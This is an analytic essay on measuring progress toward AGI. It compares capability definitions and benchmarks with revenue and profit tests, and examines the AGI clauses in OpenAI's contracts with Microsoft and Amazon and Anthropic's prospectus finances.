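# Measuring Progress Toward AGI: Revenue, Capability Tests and the Incentives They Create

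## What is being measured, and for whom

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most mental work, rather than only one job, such as playing chess. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technologies, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. Companies now raise capital on the promise of AGI and write it into contracts, and regulators want warning of it, so both need a way to tell how close it is.

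People measure progress toward AGI in two ways. Financial measures track profit, revenue or the price investors put on a company. Capability measures track what a system does on set tasks, regardless of what it earns. The two often rise together because people pay for systems that work. But they can also diverge, and then it matters a good deal which one a contract, forecast or safety rule depends on.

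### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition includes no revenue threshold, so a system could qualify without earning any money. It also leaves open whether "most" refers to tasks, occupations or wages. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes one attempt to be more specific, by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and "transformative AI" arrives once agents pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

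OpenAI's wording has varied. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning the economy. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new principles that gave AGI less prominence than the charter did.

The best-known objection to an economic definition comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Position*. They grant that such a definition has the merit of considering only what a system does, regardless of how it works. But some abilities that people count as intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price, and a system produces economic value only after somebody deploys it. A developer may have a system that could do the work but earn nothing from it for legal, ethical or social reasons.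 They therefore want a definition to rest on what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

Their own proposal grades systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, the comparison includes only fluent, literate adults. Generality is how wide a range of tasks the system does to that standard.

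| Level | Performance required | A narrow system at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
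| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues place most existing definitions of AGI at "Competent" and OpenAI's at "Exceptional", two levels higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" on its own to mean a system that performs at roughly the human median on most cognitive tasks. A system at the 60th percentile would count as AGI in that sense but fall well short of OpenAI's definition.

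A practical weakness of the ladder is that nobody can yet compute a system's place on it. Morris and colleagues decline to say which tasks belong in the test. They leave the share of tasks a system must pass as an open research question, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a further criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to splitting generality into just "narrow" and "general" and propose five grades of breadth instead.

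In March 2026, DeepMind returned to the problem with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. An evaluator would give a system private tasks for each faculty, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The evaluator would then plot where the system falls among those people on each faculty, producing a ten-part profile. These profiles are hypothetical so far. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social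 cognition, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public hackathon to build tests that fill those gaps.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a numerical score for progress toward AGI, which it defines as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model in human intelligence testing, with each ability worth 10 points. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%.

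The scores for each ability are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 earns the full 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge and 7 for reasoning on new problems. It earns 0 for storing new long-term memories, as GPT-4 did. Adding up the ten scores lets a high score in one ability make up for a zero in another, so a system that could never retain anything new might still reach 90%. A geometric mean would put GPT-5 at zero, because it multiplies the scores together. Choosing between these methods is a matter of judgment. The figures are also dated, since in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

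Hendrycks and colleagues say their score concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they do not offer it as a predictor of automation. A rise in the score from 27% to 57% therefore doesn't directly show how much more anyone would pay for the AI.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, would reject both approaches. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, because he argues that a developer can get high scores on known tasks with enough data and narrow tuning.

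Definitions this different lead to different verdicts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026) declares that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, meets the first of four stages in a definition Forrester had published thirteen months earlier. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* looked at earlier models and concluded that they were not AGI under the most prominent definitions, because they were still worse than almost all humans at some cognitive tasks. The two verdicts do not strictly contradict each other, since they concern different models.

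Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against the main families of definition. The claim passed under the definition based on task performance but failed under DeepMind's levels, the psychometric score and Chollet's learning efficiency. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI had replaced labour. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the result is more an illustration than a finding. The conclusion about power still seems sound: whoever sets the working definition also determines when a company can announce that it has reached AGI, and that timing can move valuations and hasten or delay regulation.

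### What revenue counts

Revenue looks like an escape from all this, since a dollar is a dollar on any definition. It is simply usage multiplied by price:

revenue = usage × price

If a developer sells 10 trillion tokens a month (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) at $5 per million, its monthly revenue is $50 million. Usage depends on capability, adoption, computing supply and competition. A better model can do more jobs, but firms need time to rebuild their routines around a tool, and many take years. A developer also cannot sell answers that it lacks the chips to produce. Rivals take some of the demand and push prices down.

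Revenue can therefore grow while the model stays the same. If the developer has customers waiting and opens a new data centre, usage might rise from 10 to 15 trillion tokens and revenue from $50 million to $75 million. A rival's outage would also tend to raise revenue.

Capability can also grow without revenue growing. If a rival matches an improvement and halves its price, a developer who matches the new price must double its usage to keep the same revenue. A developer may also finish a much stronger model but withhold it because it seems dangerous, and that model earns no revenue while it is withheld. Morris and colleagues had this second case in mind. It is a problem for using revenue to measure progress, because the measure would be lowest when the developer had most reason to worry.

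Anyone who infers capability from revenue has to assume that adoption, supply, competition and price stayed constant, or check the result against a capability series such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

A revenue figure may also be either recognised revenue or a run rate. Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. If a customer pays $120 in January for a year's subscription, the company books $10 each month. Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, for instance one month's revenue times twelve. The two can differ widely when a company is growing fast. If monthly revenue climbs in equal steps from $5 million in January to $60 million in December, recognised revenue for the year is $390 million and the December run rate is $720 million. A company can honestly report either figure,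 but the run rate matches the next year's revenue only if monthly revenue stays at December's level. It will be too low if growth continues and too high if December was a fluke.

### What a test counts

The basic tool for measuring capability is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might consist of 500 programming problems, scored by how many a model solves. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. If those models solve 490, 492 and 493 of the 500 problems, for example, the gaps may be due to luck or to a few faulty problems.

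Another complication is the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. The same model may fail a long puzzle when it has to work from a bare transcript but solve it when the harness keeps tidy notes. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two different harnesses. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with such a gain to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system with its tools, because developers often do not disclose the inner parts and customers use the whole system anyway. The drawback is that a score then describes the model and harness together, so a reader comparing two models needs to know which harness each one used.

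Keeping test questions private also matters, because a model's score reflects memory if the answers were in its training data. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for test items that developers have never seen and for an independent party to audit the results. A good score may also overstate how well a model works for users. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in principle but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best images.

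### What a reward does to a measure

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities tried to use them to guide decisions. The general form of Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people gain by moving it. The crudest way to move a measure is to cheat. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating.

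That story comes from a footnote in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The paper's main argument is more troubling because it doesn't depend on anyone cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom study an agent who divides effort among several tasks for a principal, who sets the pay but can measure only some of the tasks. Suppose an hour of work is equally burdensome to the agent whichever task it goes to. The agent then puts each hour where it pays best. An unmeasured task pays nothing extra, so any bonus on a measured task, however small, draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is essential, the principal does best to offer a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not care, and the result holds even if the contractor does not mind risk.

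In a small example that applies the model to AI, a research team splits its time between raising a benchmark score and safety work. It will gladly work 40 weeks for fixed pay on whatever its managers ask. Extra weeks are increasingly costly to it: 1 unit for the 41st, 2 for the 42nd, and so on. The value to the public, before costs, is the square root of the product of weeks spent on the score and weeks spent on safety, so it is zero if the team does only one kind of work.

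| Pay | Score weeks | Safety weeks | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay, managers ask for an even split | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bonus of 5 per score week | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Same bonus, with 20 weeks reserved for safety | 25 | 20 | 22.4 |

With the bonus, the team works harder than before and more than doubles its work on the score. An outsider who sees only the score would consider the year a great success. If the bonus is cut from 5 to 1, the team works 41 weeks and still spends all of them on the score. Even a team that itself valued safety work at 3 per week would do none while the bonus was 5.

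Real companies are less extreme, for two reasons that fit the model. The first week of safety work is probably worth more than the twentieth, so a company that cares at all about safety will do some. More important, the two kinds of work may help each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, a bonus for the measured task becomes more attractive. Work that makes an AI model follow instructions reliably plausibly raises both its sales and its safety. Spending months looking for dangerous behaviour before a launch seems much closer to a straight trade-off between the two, so the economic model applies better there.

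Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies. The principal can limit the agent's freedom to pursue the bonus, as the reserved weeks do in the table, though somebody has to check that those weeks were spent on safety work. Or the principal can separate the jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage. A safety team whose pay does not depend on launches, or an outside evaluator, would be an example.

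### Three users and four questions

Investors want to know what a company will earn, and they want a figure they can compare with a rival's. Audited revenue meets these needs well, unlike a ten-part cognitive profile. Early warning of danger matters to investors mainly when the danger threatens earnings.

A developer's research staff want quick, detailed results that show where a model is weak, and they can accept a rough test if it helps them decide what to fix next. Their company may then put one of those rough scores in a launch announcement. This creates a reward for raising the score, so Goodhart's law applies to it.

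The regulator has the hardest job. A legal duty needs a threshold that a court can apply and that outsiders can verify without trusting the company, and the duty must take effect before the harm occurs. These requirements are hard to meet together. Revenue is easy to audit but tends to arrive late, while a test for a dangerous ability can be run early, but its harness, tasks and pass mark are open to dispute.

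For any particular measure, then, an outsider can ask four things.

1. What does it measure? Run rate, recognised revenue, a score on one test and a position among human adults are different quantities, even when people use all of them as evidence of progress toward AGI.
2. Who controls the result? A company that picks the definition, runs the test and announces the score has more room to flatter itself than one that submits to an auditor.
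3. What depends on it? Fletcher and Khan argue that a reported profit threshold in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft may have rewarded postponement and vagueness about what the systems could do, with the technology itself unchanged.
4. Does it lead or lag the capability that matters for safety?

The last of these is easy to get wrong because the dangerous capability may be narrow. Morris and colleagues warn about the order in which systems gain skills, giving the example of one that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Such a system could be rated "Emerging" on the ladder, score poorly on memory and earn no revenue. Revenue and a general AGI score would both lag the danger. Only a test of that specific ability, run before release, could detect it in advance.

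## AGI as a contract term: OpenAI's deals with Microsoft and Amazon

From July 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose some of its rights once OpenAI reached AGI. Little money depended on the clause at first, but by 2026 it affected payments of billions of dollars a year. By then the two companies had already rewritten the test for AGI twice, and they then dropped the clause.

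| From | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Its licence to the AGI system, and other commercial terms |
| 2023 | Reportedly, systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | The board, in consultation with Microsoft | The same |
| October 2025 | No published definition | OpenAI declared, an expert panel verified | Its revenue share, exclusive rights and access to research methods |
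| April 2026 | No test | Nobody | Nothing |

### The 2019 contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said in its announcement that it needed a lot of capital for computing, and that building a product to pay for it would mean changing its focus. It decided instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The licence would not cover AGI.

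The same announcement described an AGI as a system that masters a field of study to the level of a world expert, and masters more fields than any one person. The contract, a 36-page document that became public only in May 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Musk v. Altman, used a different definition. As quoted in techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it matches the definition in OpenAI's charter, except that it refers to "a highly autonomous system" rather than "systems". A system that was world-class at mathematics, chemistry and musical composition might meet the announcement's definition but not the contract's, if it couldn't also do most of the work that people get paid for.

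Read literally, the singular "system" would exclude a family of specialised models that only collectively outperform people at most jobs. It is unclear whether a court would have read it that way, and the trial did not settle the question. Elon Musk claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and The Information reports that the judge barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

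VentureBeat reported that the six people then on OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that such a system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. The exclusion fitted the nonprofit's mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, because a board that had already licensed AGI to one company would have had less freedom to decide who could use it and how.

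But the same board oversaw the business that would gain from a declaration. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler calls this a huge conflict of interest, and notes that the board was supposed to consult Microsoft first, a weaker protection than a veto. Windows Central reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, and that its recourse would have been to sue OpenAI for bad faith. A judge would then have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant, which the charter does not define.

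### The $100 billion test

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft added a profit threshold to their agreement. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim, which came to about $100 billion. This test became known as "sufficient AGI". The Information reported these terms in December 2024, drawing on documents OpenAI had given to investors, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

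The $100 billion figure came from OpenAI's fundraising, and was roughly the total of the capped returns OpenAI had promised its early investors. The test makes sense as protection for those investors, because it stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI and ending Microsoft's licence while the technology was still worth little. But it is a strange definition of AGI, because if OpenAI had promised those investors twice as much, the threshold would have doubled without any change to a model.

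Many retellings left out the word "ability". Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* described the test as systems "generating $100 billion in profits". Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* took it to mean that OpenAI itself had to make at least $100 billion, and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever" because OpenAI was so unprofitable.

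If OpenAI had needed to earn the $100 billion in profit first, AGI would have looked remote in 2024. OpenAI projected revenue of $4 billion for that year, and at that rate it would have needed 25 years to reach $100 billion even with no costs. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reported that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, and Windows Central's *A leaked document suggests OpenAI will hit AGI* put the possible losses before then at $44 billion.

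Under the wording that The Information reported, however, OpenAI had to show only that its systems could earn the money. It might have done so in a year when it lost billions, for example by presenting signed contracts, profit margins and a sales forecast. OpenAI could therefore have met the test years before it earned the profits. The main advantage of a profit test is that an accountant can check it, but no accountant can audit what a company will earn in 2032. OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to agree on how many years to count, what customers would pay and how much business rivals would take. OpenAI could have made a much higher forecast than Microsoft even if both companies were honest.

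The clause may also have mattered less to Microsoft than it seemed. According to The Decoder, a single unnamed source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If the source is right, declaring AGI before 2030 would have changed the price and terms of Microsoft's access more than the access itself.

### A scale with no mark for AGI

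In July 2024, while the profit test was in force, the press reported that OpenAI had begun to rank its progress on a five-level scale, from chatbots at Level 1 to systems that can do the work of an organisation at Level 5. Fortune (2024) asked whether AGI belonged at Level 4, where AI aids in inventions, or beyond Level 5. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compared the scale to the levels used for self-driving vehicles and noted that it did not mention systems acting on their own initiative. The 2019 contract required a "highly autonomous" system, so even a Level 5 system would not automatically have met the contractual definition of AGI.

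OpenAI had a definition in its charter, a profit figure in its contract and a scale with no level marked as AGI. Leaving AGI unmarked had a commercial advantage. If OpenAI had said publicly that AGI began at Level 4, Microsoft could have quoted the statement to resist a declaration at Level 3. OpenAI would also have committed itself to a view that later research might overturn. A developer has reason to be careful about publishing any clear test for AGI when a large payment depends on the term, even if outside researchers would find the test useful.

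### The expert panel

OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration.

Microsoft would receive its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI, as would the exclusive right of its Azure cloud to offer OpenAI's models to software developers. Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on AGI. It ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety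 guardrails". Microsoft also held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

Extending Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI reversed the original bargain. In 2019 the clause had kept AGI out of Microsoft's commercial licence, which left the nonprofit board free to decide what to do with it. From October 2025, Microsoft could use an AGI on the same schedule as any other model, subject to guardrails that the announcement did not describe. Only the terms on money, exclusivity and research secrets still depended on AGI. Most of whatever protection the clause had given the public therefore ended six months before the clause was removed.

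One remaining condition, on Microsoft's research rights, could have affected safety. Those rights covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use. If the panel had verified AGI, Microsoft would have lost its rights to these models just as they became most capable, and one fewer outside company would have had a claim to see them. This is only a weak safety concern, because Microsoft's interest in the models was commercial and the published terms gave it no role in checking their safety.

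The panel reduced OpenAI's power to decide in its own favour, but it did not settle what AGI is. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that neither the panel's procedure nor its definition of AGI was clear. Siegler asked who would sit on the panel and doubted that its members could define AGI when the companies could not. According to Willison, the two companies said jointly in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but they published neither.

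The panel could also act only after OpenAI declared AGI. Its review protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but the published terms gave neither Microsoft nor the panel a way to raise the matter if OpenAI reached AGI and did not declare it.

### What a month was worth

Transformer reports that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was roughly 20%. Press reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion a year, on the word of unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. With those two numbers, the value of a month's delay under the October 2025 terms would have been:

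$70 billion ÷ 12 × 20% ≈ $1.2 billion

OpenAI would have lost that much to Microsoft for each month that passed before verification. The net figure was probably smaller, because Microsoft was also paying OpenAI a share of some of its own revenue until April 2026. The calculation is also hypothetical, because the clause was gone by the time OpenAI's revenue reportedly reached this level.

OpenAI projected $4 billion of revenue for 2024, and the same 20% share of that is about $67 million a month. Sales growth had therefore raised the amount at stake more than seventeenfold in about two years. A vague definition of AGI is tolerable when little depends on it, but with $14 billion a year at stake, each side would have had good reason to spend heavily on lawyers and expert witnesses.

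Fletcher and Khan worried that the profit threshold rewarded delaying a declaration of AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft benefited from delay, but OpenAI, which controlled the declaration, stood to gain from making it early. The panel was meant to guard against a premature declaration, though it would have had no public standard to cite.

### The amendment of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI removed the AGI condition from their agreement, and both published the same list of terms (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through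 any cloud provider.

Neither company explicitly announced the end of the AGI clause. Willison inferred it from the phrase about technology progress, as did Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows Microsoft, and the phrase has no other obvious meaning.

The size of the cap is less certain. The Information reported a figure of $38 billion from one person with knowledge of the deal, and Reuters repeated it in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the figure, according to The Standard's *OpenAI Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US38 billion*. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* includes an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030.

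That estimate depends on very fast growth. The $38 billion in payments and $97 billion in savings add up to $135 billion, which is 20% of $675 billion in revenue. If OpenAI's revenue instead stayed at $70 billion a year from May 2026 to the end of 2030, it would total about $327 billion. Microsoft's uncapped share would be about $65 billion, and the cap would save OpenAI about $27 billion.

Under the new terms, OpenAI can no longer end the payments early by reaching AGI, and Microsoft can no longer collect much more than the $38 billion cap if AGI comes late. If the cap counts only payments made after the amendment, OpenAI would reach it after another $190 billion of revenue at a 20% share, which would take about two years and nine months at a steady $70 billion a year. On the revenue share alone, Microsoft does better under the new terms only if the panel would have verified AGI before then.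 Microsoft may have agreed without expecting AGI that soon, because it was also trading other things in the deal, including its exclusive licence and its own payments to OpenAI.

The amendment also reduced the contractual consequences of talking about AGI. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" in connection with GPT-6 Astra, his remark did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

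### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

Two months before Microsoft and OpenAI dropped their clause, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. In an accompanying commercial deal, OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, became the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents (OpenAI, 2026).

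Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, sets out two stages of investment in OpenAI. Amazon had to invest $15 billion on 31 March 2026, and Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes a later filing confirming that it did so in the first quarter. Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares whenever it liked, but had to buy them all if OpenAI either met "specified milestones" or listed its shares on a US stock market. If neither happened by 31 December 2028, the obligation would end.

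The contract is Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter that the companies signed on 27 February. Its term for the milestone is "Mandatory Funding Event", and Amazon blacked out the definition in the public copy. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to buy the remaining 50,895,254 shares for about $688 each. Amazon also blacked out a list of events that could suspend its obligation. The commitment would lapse if the companies' collaboration agreement, which they have not published, ended.

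OpenAI would have reported the milestone, just as it would have declared AGI under the Microsoft deal. The unredacted text of the letter mentions no independent panel to check the report. Disputes would have gone to a court in Delaware, where either company could seek an order forcing the other to carry out the deal.

Several journalists suspected that the secret milestone was AGI. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) cites a February report by The Information that the conditions could include a stock market listing or AGI, and GeekWire mentions similar speculation by The Verge and others. Later accounts are less specific. LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek report based on the Financial Times, describes the condition as the presentation of an innovative product.

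GeekWire took a comment by Altman as a sign that the milestone was something other than AGI. He told CNBC, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". He may have meant to deny any AGI condition, but his words rule out only new deals that end at AGI, and the suspected arrangement with Amazon would have started a payment at that point.

If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to declare it between late February and late April 2026, when both contracts were in force. A declaration that satisfied Amazon's terms would have brought in $35 billion within seven business days. If the panel had then agreed, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would also have stopped.

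Amazon has now invested the full $35 billion, although LiFO states that OpenAI had met neither condition. PYMNTS, citing Amazon's filing of 31 July 2026, reports that the company invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon gave no reason for paying.

The split payment fits that account, because a Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, while a voluntary purchase could cover any portion. It doesn't prove that Amazon acted voluntarily, since the letter also allowed a partial purchase if the law permitted Amazon to buy only some of the shares at first.

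金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), an AI-generated Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, gives a possible reason for the timing. According to the summary, people familiar with the matter said Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. The earlier terms had restricted what OpenAI could run on AWS, and Microsoft had considered legal action over the Amazon deal. An automatic summary is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. Directions on Microsoft also mentions that Microsoft suggested it might dispute the deal but did not go to court. If the explanation is right, Amazon agreed to pay because OpenAI's cloud contracts changed, and progress toward AGI had little to do with it.

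### Is a profit test any better?

The best argument for a profit test is that somebody can check it. A judge can read audited accounts, but would struggle to decide whether a system outperforms people at most of the work in an economy. A developer can't pass the test by choosing a favourable benchmark, and an investor knows in advance how much it will receive before its rights end.

This argument holds for profit that a company has already earned, although the parties still have to settle some accounting questions. Suppose a system brings in $30 billion a year and costs $18 billion to run and sell. Its profit is $12 billion a year, so it earns $100 billion in a little over eight years. If the developer also spends $10 billion a year on training the next system, and the contract counts that as a cost, the profit falls to $2 billion a year and reaching $100 billion takes 50 years. The parties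 can address this by carefully specifying in the contract which costs count. It is much harder to write terms that resolve the uncertainty in a test of what systems could earn.

The main objection is that profit, like revenue, depends on the market as well as the machine. The same hypothetical system, with the same usage and running costs, could face very different competitors:

| Competition | Revenue per year | Running costs | Profit per year | Time to earn $100 billion |
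|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | $40 billion | $18 billion | $22 billion | About 4.5 years |
| One close rival | $30 billion | $18 billion | $12 billion | About 8.3 years |
| Price war | $15 billion | $18 billion | Loss of $3 billion | Never |

The system can do the same work in every row. In a price war, AI might become cheap, capable and common without any developer passing the test, while a developer with a weaker system and a monopoly could pass it comfortably.

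A defender of the test could argue that Microsoft and OpenAI were dividing up money and had no duty to produce a good theory of intelligence. I think this successfully defends the contract, but it also removes any reason to call the threshold AGI. If the purpose is to guarantee an investor a certain return, the contract can simply state that return. The April 2026 terms come close to doing so, since payments stop at the end of 2030 or at the cap, and an accountant can verify either.

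The difference between earned profit and the ability to earn it could have mattered for safety. Suppose OpenAI had built a system that could do most jobs but also carry out serious cyberattacks, and had kept it off the market for a year. Under a test of earned profit, the system would have added nothing toward the $100 billion, so OpenAI would have lost sales and also paid Microsoft its 20% for longer. Under the ability test, OpenAI could have argued that the withheld system already qualified, but Microsoft would have had good reason to dispute a profit forecast for a product that nobody could buy.

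## Revenue as the measure: run rates and Anthropic's prospectus

The public has never been able to check OpenAI's revenue, because the figures come from leaks and the company's own statements. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances on 26 October 2026, when it filed a prospectus (Form S-1) with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results on 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Outsiders can now compare the run rates Anthropic had announced since early 2025 with the revenue it recorded, and read what it tells investors about better models, safety and delay.

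### The accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives the figures from 2023 to June 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) adds the third quarter. First-quarter revenue is the first-half figure minus the second-quarter figure.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | Loss of $2.98 billion |
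| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Loss of $8.06 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.73 billion | Loss of $1.67 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.56 billion | Profit of $0.97 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $16.96 billion | Loss of $0.57 billion |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter and returned to a loss in the third. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that a primary cause of the loss was $5 billion of computing capacity secured through short-term commitments, which cost far more than multi-year contracts. Computing and infrastructure costs rose from 55% of revenue in the first half of the year to about 59% in the third quarter.

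The net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $94 billion of it, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), was a non-cash charge on convertible notes (debt that turns into shares) and similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed the noteholders became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The net loss therefore grew largely because investors valued the company more highly, and it would be a mistake to read it as a sign of poor progress.

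Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in those nine months, though none supplied more than 10%. In 2025, two customers supplied 12% each, according to a summary of Reuters reporting in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) finds that this dependence is easing, because customers outside the top five supplied 79% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 64% in the first. Spending by the top five still rose, from $1.7 billion in the first quarter to about $3.6 billion in the third.

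Most of this income could shrink quickly. Around 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that many customers have no long-term contract.

Anthropic's own obligations are firmer. It has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months. That is about twice the $35 billion of revenue Anthropic booked in the year to September, so it needs a lot of growth just to meet its commitments. Either side can cancel the deals with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. But Anthropic must pay Google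 at least $114.5 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, almost regardless of how much capacity it uses.

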